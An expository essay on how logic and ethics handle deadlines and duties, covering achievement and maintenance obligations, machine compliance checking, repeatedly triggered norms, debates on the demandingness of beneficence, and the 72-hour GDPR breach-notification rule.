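- Termination: the baker is obliged to deliver on day t and delivers on day t ⇝ he is not obliged to deliver on day t + 1.
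- Violation: the wedding is on day w, and the baker is still obliged to deliver on day w ⇒ there is a violation on day w.

If the couple order on day 0, the wedding is on day 12 and no cake arrives, the baker is in violation on day 12 and has no duty to deliver on day 13. Delivery ends the duty only from the following day, so a cake that arrives on day 12 is also late. This fits the word "before" if the model counts in hours, but is harsh on the baker if the model counts in days. The invoice rules avoid the problem by checking a 30-day limit on day 31.

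The two achievement obligations also differ if the deadline never comes. The date of the wedding is one of the conditions in the baker's initiation rule, so if the couple call the wedding off, he never has a duty under the rules, even if he has already started baking. The invoice pattern works even when the deadline is not known in advance. Governatori and colleagues give the example "I must finish work before dinner", said by someone who does not know when dinner will be. If dinner never comes, this duty remains in force, but the speaker cannot violate it.

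### Nine kinds of deadline

The typology has four parameters, each with two values. A deadline can attach to an obligation or a permission, and either can concern achievement or maintenance. There may or may not be an explicit sanction, and the obligation or permission may or may not persist after the deadline. Governatori and colleagues reject seven of the sixteen resulting combinations.

Persistence makes sense only for achievement obligations. The deadline of a permission or of a maintenance obligation is by definition the moment at which it stops, which rules out six combinations. A sanction makes no sense for an achievement permission, since a person who does not use a right has done nothing wrong. This rules out one more. The other nine all have examples:

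| Kind | Explicit sanction | Persists after the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement obligation | yes | yes | pay the invoice within 30 days, or owe a fine as well |
| Achievement obligation | yes | no | deliver the cake before the wedding, or lose the right to payment |
| Achievement obligation | no | yes | pay the invoice within 30 days |
| Achievement obligation | no | no | arrive before dinner |
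| Achievement permission | no | no | return a product within 30 days |
| Maintenance obligation | yes | no | keep a positive balance for 30 days, or have the account blocked |
| Maintenance obligation | no | no | keep a positive balance for 30 days |
| Maintenance permission | yes | no | stay overdrawn for at most 30 days in a row, then pay 10% interest |
| Maintenance permission | no | no | stay overdrawn for at most 30 days in a row |

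Permissions belong in the list because one person's right can impose a duty on another. If a customer may return a product for 30 days, the seller has to take it back during those 30 days but doesn't have to afterwards. People often say that the customer "must" return the product in time, but only in the practical sense that a traveller who wants to get to Rome must catch the last train at 22:05. The traveller breaks no rule by staying at home.

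A maintenance permission can soften a maintenance obligation. The customer who may be overdrawn for 30 days in a row does not have to watch her balance every day, as long as she returns to credit in time. The permission begins again whenever her balance goes from positive to negative, so she could spend a single day in credit between 30-day overdrafts and still comply, despite being overdrawn for most of the year.

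In the only test of the typology on a real document, Governatori and colleagues applied it to the contract under which one of them, Joris Hulstijn, rented a berth in a marina. The marina had to keep the berth free for him from 1 April to 1 November, which is a maintenance obligation, and he had to pay within ten weekdays of the invoice, which is an achievement obligation. Most of the obligations had explicit sanctions. The exceptions were the harbour rules on noise, waste and safety, where the unstated sanction was removal from the marina. The contract contained no achievement obligation of the wedding-cake type, but a single contract cannot show how common each type is.

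The wording of a clause also may not settle which type of obligation it creates. One clause in the contract renewed the agreement automatically unless a party withdrew, so the duty ended on the end date only if a party did so. The researchers found several ways to represent this clause, each with a different legal meaning.

### After the breach

Once the customer misses the deadline, her persistent obligation to pay no longer has a time bound. Under the invoice rules, nonpayment counts as a violation only once, on day 31. She still has to pay after that, but continued nonpayment is not a new violation. Her duty is then as open-ended as the seller's undated duty to hand over a receipt.

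*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* calls such obligations perdurant and gives an example from the Australian telecommunications code of 2012. A supplier has to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, and still has to acknowledge it after missing that deadline. The formal definition lets the obligation continue past its deadline until some last moment, but does not specify a second breach if the obligation is still unmet then.

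Creditors get around this by charging for delay. Rong and Ding describe a loan with no date for repaying the principal, where the borrower owes interest every year until she repays it. Each year's interest can have a due date even though the principal has none. Their formula uses the strong "until", which requires that she eventually repay, so it is false if she never does. The weak "until" would cover that case too.

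A fine is the more usual remedy. Governatori and colleagues add a rule to the invoice that a customer who commits a violation on day t must pay a fine from day t onwards. In the run without payment, she owes both the invoice and the fine from day 31. But the fine is itself an achievement obligation with no deadline, so a customer who ignores the invoice can ignore the fine too without committing a second violation. Governatori and colleagues note that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce sanctions, which leads to a "cascade" of obligations. A fine due within 14 days needs another rule for customers who miss that deadline, and so on.

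The cascade stops at a sanction that the violator does not have to carry out. In the bank's case, the account is blocked from day 20, the first day of the shortfall, whether or not the customer cooperates. In the baker's case, the couple's duty to pay lapses on day 13. If that duty comes from another rule, such as a general rule that customers pay for what they order, the sanction has to override that rule.

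A sanction can also outlast the duty it enforces, so it needs its own time limit. The customer had to keep a positive balance only until day 30, but the rule blocks her account indefinitely because no other rule unblocks it.

Some legal systems let violators make amends. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* calls a violated obligation "compensated" if the violator meets every obligation that the violation triggered. Those obligations can have compensations of their own, so a late payer who also pays the fine late, but then pays the surcharge on the fine, has still compensated for the original breach. A stricter version accepts only the first compensation. In either version, a business process with a compensated violation still complies with the law, though less ideally than one with no violation.

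Compensation can provide the bound on effort that the three-part obligation lacks. Suppose that a baker can deliver on time only by hiring a van for 300 euros, and that the contract lets him make amends for a missed delivery by paying 200 euros. His duty lapses at the wedding, so he can pay the 200 euros and owe nothing more. The compensation therefore caps what the duty can cost him. If the duty were persistent, he would still owe the cake after paying the 200 euros, so the payment would not cap his costs.

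### Fulfilment in advance

Under the invoice rules, payment ends the duty to pay only if that duty is already in force on the day of payment. When the invoice arrives on day 0, a customer who has already paid therefore acquires a duty to pay again, and if she doesn't, she is in violation on day 31.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* therefore separates "preemptive" obligations, which an agent can fulfil before they come into force, from non-preemptive ones. A supplier's obligation to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, because the supplier cannot acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. A preemptive example is the obligation in Australia's anti-money-laundering law that requires a person who moves cash across the border, in some cases, to report the movement at any time before it takes place. On the article's reading, this duty comes into force with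 the movement itself, so only an earlier report can fulfil it.

A model can allow an obligation to be fulfilled in advance even if nobody decided that it should. In the model in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020), a fact stays true until a later task reverses it. If a task makes "the customer has paid" true before the invoice arrives, it is still true when the invoice arrives, so the achievement obligation is met at once. This is sensible for a single invoice but less so for a safety inspection that has to follow each repair, since "inspected" would still be true from the previous inspection.

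### Results that do not last

A result can satisfy an achievement obligation without lasting, like the table that was clean on Monday and filthy by Wednesday. Suppose the customer pays on day 20 and has the bank recall the transfer on day 25. Her duty ended on day 21 and no rule brings it back, so on day 31 she is still compliant, even though the money is back in her own account. The same is true in the process models of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues. In their sample process, one task makes a condition true and the last task makes it false again. By their definition, an execution with both tasks satisfies an obligation to achieve that condition, even though the condition is false when the process ends.

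The remedy is to follow the achievement obligation with a maintenance obligation, for which the achievement serves as the trigger:

- The customer pays on day t ⇒ she is obliged to leave the payment in place from day t + 1 to day t + 60.

The 60 days are arbitrary, but the duty needs some end date. Without one, a duty that one act was supposed to settle would become a maintenance obligation that never ends. The effort required by the second obligation also varies a great deal. Leaving a payment alone takes none, while keeping a table clean in a busy office means cleaning it repeatedly.

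A less demanding obligation is enough if the result matters only at one known moment. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* defines a "punctual" obligation as one in force at a single step of a process. A duty to have the table clean when the meeting opens is of this kind, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the table clean afterwards.

### Can temporal logic express such norms?

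All these refinements concern what happens to a duty after someone has fulfilled or violated it. Governatori designed his fictional privacy act to show that linear temporal logic handles this badly. The act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
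3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

In his test case, a firm without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information. But the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so it was not allowed to collect medical information either, and it has no defence for doing so.

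His translation expresses permission incorrectly. Deontic logic usually treats "permitted" as "not forbidden", and F is related to G in the same way, so if G expresses a prohibition, F seems the natural choice for a permission. The third section then becomes "if the firm never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". If the firm illegally collects personal information, the condition is false and the formula no longer prohibits collecting medical information.

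Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" does not mean "will happen". They leave permission out and describe the courses of events directly, with one formula for each verdict:

- Full compliance: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)). At every moment, there is a court order or the firm collects nothing.
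- Weak compliance: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical). The firm illegally collects personal information at least once, destruction follows every time, and it never illegally collects medical information.
- Violation: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))). At some moment without an order, the firm collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it.

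Every possible course of events satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and they correctly classify the firm in the test case as a violator.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that one can always work out which histories are legal and then find formulas to fit them, but people must first do the legal reasoning that the logic was supposed to do. His objection has some force here, because Alechina and colleagues had to work out for themselves that the third section amounts to requiring a court order, and their formulas don't include the link between the two permissions. If parliament later allowed licensed researchers to collect personal information, adding one rule to a system of defeasible rules would also give them permission to collect medical information, whereas somebody would have to rewrite all three formulas in the temporal version.

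But their formulas are true of a course of events when nobody has breached the duty in it, as a compliance specification must be. They also apply to histories that nobody had in mind when writing them. The paradox also arises outside temporal logic. Governatori shows that standard deontic logic has it, because that logic counts whatever is true in some legal state as permitted, and a compensated violation leads to a state that is still legal in a sense.

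Neither side gives the compensation a deadline. The formula for weak compliance only requires destruction to follow eventually, so nobody can prove from a finite record that a firm still holding the data has broken the law. Alechina and colleagues concede in a footnote that in real life there would be a time limit. They also suggest a better interpretation of the defence, in which the firm does not read the data until it has destroyed them. This combines a maintenance obligation to leave the data unread with an achievement obligation to destroy them, which ends the first obligation when fulfilled. The firm breaches the maintenance obligation the moment it reads the data, but the obligation to destroy them still needs a deadline.

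Governatori's own operator for compensation has a further weakness. As Alechina and colleagues restate it, the operator is satisfied if there is no violation, or if data is destroyed after at least one violation. A firm that illegally collects two sets of data, destroys the first and keeps the second would satisfy it.

### Checking compliance by machine

A company may want to know in advance whether its procedures can lead to a breach. This is harder than judging a single record, because a procedure with ten yes-or-no choices in a row has 1,024 possible executions. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues distinguish full compliance, in which every execution complies, from partial compliance, in which at least one does. They ask how the difficulty of checking depends on three features of the rules: whether there is one obligation or several, whether the obligations have triggers and deadlines or apply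 throughout, and whether their conditions are simple facts or compound formulas. All their results are for procedures without loops.

| Rules | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One obligation throughout, simple facts | polynomial | polynomial |
| One obligation with trigger and deadline, simple facts | polynomial | unknown in 2022 |
| Several obligations, simple facts | polynomial | NP-complete |
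| Any obligations, compound formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are widely believed to have no method that is fast in every case.

For full compliance, deadlines do not move a problem into a harder complexity class. The difficulty comes from compound formulas, and the proof needs only one maintenance obligation without a deadline. For any logical formula, we can build a procedure that chooses true or false for each variable, with a duty to keep the formula true throughout. Every execution complies exactly when the formula is true under all possible choices, so a fast test of compliance would also be a fast test of logical truth, which is coNP-complete.

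For simple facts, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues search for a single failure instead of listing the executions, because one failure is enough to show that the procedure is not fully compliant. A failure could be, for example, a trigger followed by a deadline with no fulfilment in between. They treat the procedure as a tree of nested parts, look for pieces of this pattern in the smallest parts, and combine the results on the way up.

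Finding one execution that satisfies every obligation (partial compliance) becomes hard as soon as there are several obligations, even if each concerns a simple fact and applies throughout. Because this is so even when each duty is easy to satisfy on its own, bounding the duties separately does not guarantee that an agent can easily find a way to meet them all.

Judging what has already happened is much easier, and the rule system GUCON does this for hospital records. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* describes a program that takes rules, a database of dated events and a time, and classifies each obligation at that time. An obligation is active between its start and its deadline, fulfilled if the agent acted within that period, and expired once the deadline has passed. In the article's example, a patient's stay ends at 10:30 and her doctor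 signs the diagnosis report at 12:30, ten hours before the deadline. By the next morning the deadline has passed, so the program classifies the obligation as both fulfilled and expired.

The developers tested the program's speed on synthetic records of 100 patients. They varied the number of rules from 5 to 21 and the size of the database from 100,000 to a million statements, and running time grew roughly in proportion to both. Such checks are therefore practical for records of moderate size.

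GUCON's timed obligations cover only a small part of the 2007 typology. They all require an action rather than a lasting condition, and none continues to bind after its deadline. In one scenario, a doctor must share a treatment plan with a patient once the laboratory results are ready. This obligation has no deadline, so a hospital that never shares the plan passes every check.

The system's formal definition and its published algorithm also treat late action differently. Under the definition, an obligation is violated if the deadline has passed and the database contains no record of the action. A doctor who signs after 13 hours instead of 12 has therefore neither fulfilled nor violated the obligation. The algorithm also counts an action after the deadline as a violation, so it would report the doctor. None of the ten published test cases includes a late signature, so they don't expose the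 difference.

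## Duties that are triggered again and again

An invoice arrives once, so everyone can tell when its 30 days begin. Other triggers last for a while or keep coming back. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a fire alarm. When it rings, everyone has to leave the building within 10 minutes. They write this norm as (alarm is ringing, person has left, 10). It applies in any state where the alarm is ringing and the person is still inside, and it sets a deadline 10 minutes after that state. If the alarm rings without a break, the norm applies again at minute 1, at minute 2 and so on, setting another deadline each time.

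The norm's drafter could avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that happens only once, such as the alarm starting to ring. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk want to allow triggers that last, so they need a way to control what a repeated trigger does.

### Blocking, cancelling and shifting deadlines

Their system lets the designer specify how norms interact and when obligations end:

- Blocking: while an obligation from one norm is in force, another norm cannot create a new obligation. A norm can also block itself.
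- Cancelling: when a norm applies, it removes an obligation that another norm, or the same norm, created earlier.
- Deadline termination: an obligation ends once its deadline has passed, like the baker's duty to deliver the wedding cake.

The alarm norm should block itself, because nobody thinks a ringing alarm keeps giving people more time. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk contrast the alarm with a person who announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement 2 minutes later. They think the second announcement moves the deadline, so it should cancel the obligation from the first. The table gives the deadlines in minutes, for a model with one state per minute.

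| | Alarm rings from minute 0 onwards | Announcement at minutes 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither device | 10, 11, 12 and so on, all in force together | 10 and 12, both in force |
| Blocking | 10 | 10 |
| Cancelling | always 10 minutes away while the alarm rings | 12 |

Someone who walks out at minute 11 after the two announcements is late if the norm blocks itself and on time if it cancels itself. If it does neither, she has missed one deadline and met the other. A deadline shifts only if the earlier obligation goes away. Otherwise the obligations accumulate, and the earliest deadline still binds.

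A deadline that is repeatedly cancelled and replaced may never take effect. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a teacher who tells children to be back in the classroom within ten minutes, and later renews the order. If she renews it forever, the children never have to come back. They therefore require every chain of postponements to end. This rules out endless delay but sets no maximum. If each new triggering of the alarm norm cancelled the previous deadline, an alarm that rang for eight hours would give people eight hours and ten minutes to leave.

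Blocking also has a gap, because an obligation blocks new ones only while it lasts. Suppose someone ignores the alarm and stays inside. If her obligation persists after its deadline at minute 10, it keeps blocking new ones, and she commits a single violation. If it ends at the deadline, nothing blocks the norm any more, and the alarm, which is still ringing, triggers a new obligation due around minute 20, then another due around minute 30, and so on.

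### When one act is not enough

Leaving the building once satisfies every repetition of the alarm norm, but some repeated duties require a new act each time. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a person who has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives another 50-euro fine before the two weeks are up. Their system can distinguish the two fines because it stores each obligation with its own deadline.

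If a driver gets two fines of 50 euros, the norms have to distinguish the two payments. If the required result is just "has paid 50 euros", one payment ends both obligations. The result has to name the fine, as in "has paid the fine of 3 May". Neither blocking nor cancelling is then appropriate, because either would let the driver off 50 euros. She owes 100 euros, and if she gets a fine every ten days, she pays about 1,800 euros a year, although no single fine exceeds 50 euros.

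The driver can stop the series by obeying the traffic rules. The duty to help people in need, which moral philosophers have debated for half a century, is also triggered again and again, but the person who has to help usually can't stop others from needing help.

### Singer's argument

The philosopher Peter Singer wrote about this duty in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had made at least nine million people in East Bengal refugees. His argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) rests on the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version requires us to prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy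 clothes matter very little compared with a death.

Distance makes no difference in either version, so a refugee thousands of miles away has the same claim to help as the child. The number of other people who could help doesn't matter either. Singer considers the argument that nobody has to give more than £5, because £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough. He replies that this limit would hold only if everyone gave £5, and not everyone will.

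Rescuing the drowning child is a bounded achievement obligation. The result is clear, the rescue must happen before the child drowns, and the passer-by sacrifices little. But once the passer-by has saved one person, Singer's principle applies to the next. He accepts that, in the world as it is, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering". On the stronger version of the principle, people should give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would prevent.

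He does recognise one natural end to the series. People who give later, and know what others have given, owe no more than is still needed. The duty therefore stops when the need stops. This is a bound on result, and it doesn't help a donor who faces far more need than she can meet.

### A month of ten-euro rescues

Suppose a woman takes home 2,000 euros a month and needs 1,500 of it for rent, food and other necessities. In each of her 16 waking hours, someone asks her to save a different stranger's life by paying 10 euros within the hour. Each payment is half a percent of her monthly income, and hardly anyone would say that she may let a person die to keep 10 euros.

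| | Requests met | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| End of day 1 | 16 | 160 euros |
| Day 4, second request | 50 | 500 euros, all she can spare |
| Day 13, eighth request | 200 | 2,000 euros, her whole income |
| End of day 30, if she could borrow | 480 | 4,800 euros |

She meets every deadline until the money runs out. The total she owes depends on the number of requests and the cost of each, not on the length of the deadline. If she had 30 days to answer each request instead of an hour, more requests would be open at once and she could choose when to pay, but she would still owe 10 euros for each.

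Deadline termination doesn't help her either. If the duty to pay lapses after an hour, she can keep her 10 euros only by missing the deadline, and by then she has breached the duty and the stranger has died. An hour later the next request arrives and creates a new duty, just as the ringing alarm created a new obligation when the old one ended.

Blocking all other requests while one is open would cap her spending at about 10 euros a month, provided she always waited until the end of a 30-day deadline to pay. But blocking makes sense for the alarm because leaving once is all that any repetition requires, whereas paying for one stranger does nothing for the others. Cancelling is no better, because with 30-day deadlines each new request would cancel the one before, and she would never have to pay as long as the requests kept coming.

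### Judging each sacrifice or judging the total

The philosopher Garrett Cullity called the two ways of counting her sacrifices iterative and aggregative. Brand-Ballard explains the contrast in *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a review of Cullity's 2004 book of the same title. An iterative approach treats each further life as though it were the first, so it counts only the sacrifice needed to save that one person. An aggregative approach also counts what the agent has already given.

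Cullity argues that the iterative approach leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand. A person must keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until her share of the cost of saving one more life is by itself a large enough sacrifice to excuse her. The woman with the requests must therefore keep giving after she has spent the 500 euros she can spare, because having 10 euros less for food this week is still a small loss compared with a death. She may stop before she starves, but only when giving the next 10 euros would seriously harm her, and by then she has given up nearly everything else.

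Giving her own interests extra weight does not let her escape this result. As Cullity (2009) explains in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, however much extra weight she may give them, she must still help when her sacrifice is trivial and the other person's loss would be catastrophic, and repeating that modest requirement is enough to produce an extreme total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* makes the same point with ratios. If she must help whenever the benefit is at least ten times her sacrifice, and she does so a hundred times, the total benefit is also at least ten times her total sacrifice, so applying the same ratio to the whole series gives her no reason to stop.

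*Give Till It Hurts?* (Noggle 2009) calculates how much extra weight people would have to give their own interests to limit a duty to help that keeps recurring. Suppose someone wants to spend 5,000 dollars on guitar lessons, and learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, costs about 2 dollars, so the same money could save the sight of 2,500 people. To justify the lessons, he would have to count his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as other people's. But that weighting would also let him refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to stop a small fire from destroying a stranger's uninsured 10,000-dollar car. A weight large enough to limit the repeated demands is therefore too large when he is asked to help only once.

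The case for the iterative approach rests on a generous person's reasons for helping. She helps a man because he needs help, and the help she has already given to a thousand other people does nothing to meet his need. On this view, as Koltonski puts it in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, beneficence requires her to sacrifice as much for the "thousand-and-first person" as for the first.

Cullity nevertheless rejects the Extreme Demand, arguing from what beneficence presupposes. We ought to help people get more than bare survival. If a small effort would reunite a long-parted family, for example, it would be wrong to refuse. But nobody can have a duty to help someone get what it is wrong for that person to have, such as a working gun for a gangster. So it cannot be wrong to have a family life, friendships and projects of one's own. The Extreme Demand implies that a life with much room for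 these things is wrong, so Cullity concludes that it undermines the reasons for helping on which it is based.

Brand-Ballard objects to the gangster example. Suppose a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, and he owns some of them but stole most. His interest in his own diamonds is still a reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason to leave it there. Likewise, a drowning man's friendships can be a reason to save him even if he ought to spend less time on them and more on helping others. Leaving him to drown wouldn't make anyone more generous. This objection seems right, and it removes the contradiction that Cullity needs.

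Koltonski accepts that people have a moral right to live their own lives, but denies that this right limits the duty to help. He thinks the duty may take over the woman's life, and that this would show a fault in the world rather than in the argument. In his view, the institutions that leave so many people in desperate need also wrong her, because they create a duty that leaves her no room for everything else she cares about. This explains why her situation seems unfair, but she still has a duty to help when the next request comes.

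If Cullity's argument succeeds, it limits the total demanded of the affluent but still requires them to give. He imagines a "nightmare scenario" in which he meets people who need rescuing wherever he goes, in practically unlimited numbers. He finds it plausible that he could save lives in the mornings and have a life of his own in the afternoons. The abstract of his chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes the resulting view as "not puritanical" but still demanding.

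### Precepts that bind always, but not at every moment

Medieval theologians had already addressed duties that never seem to end. They held that affirmative precepts, such as the commandment to honour one's parents, bind always but not at every moment, while negative precepts, such as the commandment not to kill, bind always and at every moment. Thomas Aquinas applies the rule for affirmative precepts to the duty to profess one's faith. A believer need not profess it constantly, but must do so at certain times and places, for example when silence would deprive a neighbour of help that the believer owes him.

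Affirmative precepts can require action only when the occasion arises, because nobody could obey two of them if they required it at every moment. A person can obey every prohibition at once, even while asleep, since she is killing nobody, stealing nothing and telling no lies, but she cannot nurse her father, teach her children and feed the poor all at the same time. If she rests between occasions, she has not abandoned her duty. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk draw a similar distinction in their logic between a norm that is in force for a long period and the obligations it creates at particular moments.

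A precept that binds only on occasion limits the duty as long as occasions are rare. The woman with the hourly requests has an occasion in every waking hour, so the precept requires her to act all day. A defender of the rule can answer that the right circumstances include her own, such as her health, her other duties and what she has left. That reading is reasonable, but it adds a limit on how much she must sacrifice, which the rule about timing does not contain.

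Aquinas suggests such a limit elsewhere, in a passage Singer quotes to show that his own conclusion would not always have seemed extraordinary. Aquinas holds that whatever a person has "in superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor. In the example, the woman would owe the 500 euros she has left each month after necessities and could keep the rest. This limit requires more than most people give but less than the Extreme Demand does. It restricts what she owes each month but not her lifetime total, because she has another 500 euros to spare next month. The limit also leaves open what counts as a necessity.

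Negative duties are also not always as easy to combine as the example of the sleeping person suggests. Cullity points out that small restrictions on freedom add up in the same way as small gifts. Exhaust fumes greatly restrict people who are very sensitive to them, and crowds keep people who hate them indoors. Someone who competes for a job may be ruining the plans of a rival with far fewer opportunities. Giving up any one of these freedoms would be a small sacrifice and would greatly help someone else, but a person who gave up all of them could hardly leave the house. She could obey every restriction at once, since refraining takes no time, but together they would be intolerable.

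### How much latitude does Kant allow?

Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, which require fairly specific acts or omissions, from imperfect or wide duties, which require a person to adopt an end. Beneficence is a wide duty whose end is the happiness of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with such a duty has some latitude over when to act and how much to do. She may do nothing for others today as long as she does a reasonable amount over time.

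A duty to make the happiness of others one's end is neither an achievement obligation nor a maintenance obligation. An agent can't discharge it with a single gift, since the happiness of others remains her end afterwards, and she doesn't breach it by refusing once. It is also not an open-ended optimization target, even though its end can never be complete. Noggle illustrates this with Jane, who has made restoring her house one of her important aims. Nobody expects her to spend every free hour and every spare dollar on it. But if she has plenty of time and money and never does anything, we begin to doubt that she has the aim at all, and our doubt grows the longer she does nothing.

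Philosophers disagree about how much this latitude permits. On Liam Murphy's reading, a person can meet an imperfect duty by giving others a little help now and then. Judith Lichtenberg objects that so much latitude lets people do too little. This wide reading of the latitude has some support in Kant's argument that we cannot will a world in which nobody ever helps anyone, since on its own the argument rules out only a policy of never helping.

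Other readers emphasise Kant's claim that we must make other people's happiness our own end. Thomas Hill takes this to mean a "serious, major, continually relevant, life-shaping end", and Marcia Baron says it requires more than helping when it is convenient. The stricter reading better fits the idea of adopting an end. A parent who helped his child only a few times, when he had nothing else to do, would not have made the child's welfare his end.

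Noggle develops the stricter reading into his own view, without claiming that it is exactly Kant's. He holds that helping others must be one of the central projects of a person's life, on a par with the others. She doesn't have to give up her family or her deepest interests, but she must spend less on them and put some of the savings into helping. For a moderately affluent person, he suggests something like the traditional tithe. The woman in the example would then pay 200 euros a month, which covers 20 of the 480 requests.

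Noggle does not think that someone who tithes is then free to ignore everyone. If she is the only person who can save a child from a shallow pond, she can hardly claim to care about others and walk past, however much she has given. Noggle admits that his view is vague about which refusals are acceptable, but he compares it with baldness. We can usually tell who is bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

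The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a harder problem. If latitude means that a person may sometimes do less, it seems to let her refuse to help even when helping would require no sacrifice. Defenders of wide duties answer that such a refusal would show that she hasn't really adopted the end. But then she may refuse only when helping requires a significant sacrifice, so the sacrifice excuses her and latitude adds no further excuse. Latitude also doesn't protect her if doing even a modest amount of good over time requires a large sacrifice.

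### The person who comes after the limit

A fixed limit on total sacrifice caps how much repeated requests can demand, which a deadline on each rescue cannot do. If the woman owes at most 200 euros a month, she has finished by the fourth request on day 2, but the stranger who sends the fifth needs 10 euros just as badly as the person before him.

Noggle presses this objection against several philosophers who favour a limit. He imagines Alice, who has already made every sacrifice beneficence can require of her. She comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save him by getting her clothes muddy. Under a strict limit, she may walk on. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, thinks that we should follow the moral rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He admits that his own limit has this consequence, but accepts it because he sees no other way to keep morality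 from being far too demanding.

Murphy proposes a different limit, under which each person has to do only what her share would be if everyone did theirs. In Richard Arneson's counterexample, a hundred people are drowning while Mel and 99 other bystanders stand beside a hundred life preservers. If the others refuse to help, Mel's fair share is still one throw, but few people would say she may stop after saving one person. Cullity adds that when most people drop out of a common effort, those who remain should form a new group and divide the remaining work. Their fair shares then rise towards the Extreme Demand.

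Cullity tries to avoid Alice's case by letting the donor save the child and deduct the cost of the ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle replies that this works only for someone who gives in instalments. A person who has already given away a large inheritance, or worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years, may have no future donation to reduce.

David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* questions whether the size of the sacrifice can justify a limit at all. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die without one of them. It may seem too demanding to require Joe to give her a kidney, but Sally can complain that she loses even more under a morality that lets him refuse. We can count Joe's loss, but not Sally's death, as a demand only if we already believe that the losses a moral theory requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows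 them to suffer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers that demandingness concerns only the person who has the duty. Sally's death is a terrible loss, but the permission does not require her to do anything. The entry also denies that this depends on a distinction between causing harm and allowing it, because a duty not to kill can be very demanding if obeying it means allowing oneself to die. This reply defends the idea that a duty can be too demanding, but it gives Sally no reason to accept the result and does not settle where the limit should be.

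Theron Pummer, who wrote *The Rules of Rescue*, proposes a more flexible limit than a fixed cap. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), he imagines someone who can save a different stranger every hour by giving up that hour. He argues that her other sacrifices, earlier or later, can "amplify" her permission to keep an hour for herself, even though wanting it seems a weak reason to let a stranger die. As her total sacrifice grows, a further rescue has to do more good relative to what she gives up before she is required to carry it out. Eventually she is permitted to stop, although she would still have to help if she could save a life with unusually little sacrifice.

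This fits Alice's case better than a cap, and it also allows the woman with the requests to keep some of her income. A difficulty remains when each rescue requires very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry holds that the growing permission would let a person stop somewhere in a series of hundreds of ponds, but also that no amount of past sacrifice excuses her from saving a life when the further sacrifice is minimal, such as dirtying her clothes. The two claims are compatible if each pond also takes up time that she needs for her own life. If each rescue only puts more mud on the same clothes, she has to wade in every time, however many ponds there are.

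## The duty to report a data breach within 72 hours

Moral philosophers can leave the limits of a positive duty vague, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular company has done enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 33 requires an organisation to report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, which is an achievement obligation. Article 32 requires the organisation to keep personal data secure, which is a maintenance obligation with no end date.

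The duty to report falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", such as a payroll firm or a cloud provider, handles data on the controller's behalf and shares the duty to keep it secure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the law. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) quotes a definition of a breach that includes accidental loss, so a memory stick left on a train can count.

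### The parts of Article 33

The article, which GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, has more parts than the three-part obligation of trigger, requirement and deadline:

- Trigger: the controller becomes aware of a personal data breach.
- Required result: the controller has notified the authority. The notice describes the breach, its likely consequences and the countermeasures, gives a contact, and estimates the number of people and records affected.
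- Deadline: the controller must notify "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours.
- Exception: the controller need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
- Late notice: a notice sent after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay.
- Phases: a controller that cannot supply all the information at once may send it in stages, without undue further delay.

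The 72 hours are an outer limit. A controller that has everything it needs to report after two hours but waits until hour 71 may already have delayed unduly. It is easy to check whether a report missed the 72-hour limit, but deciding whether there was "undue delay" requires judging how serious the breach was and how fast the controller could have acted.

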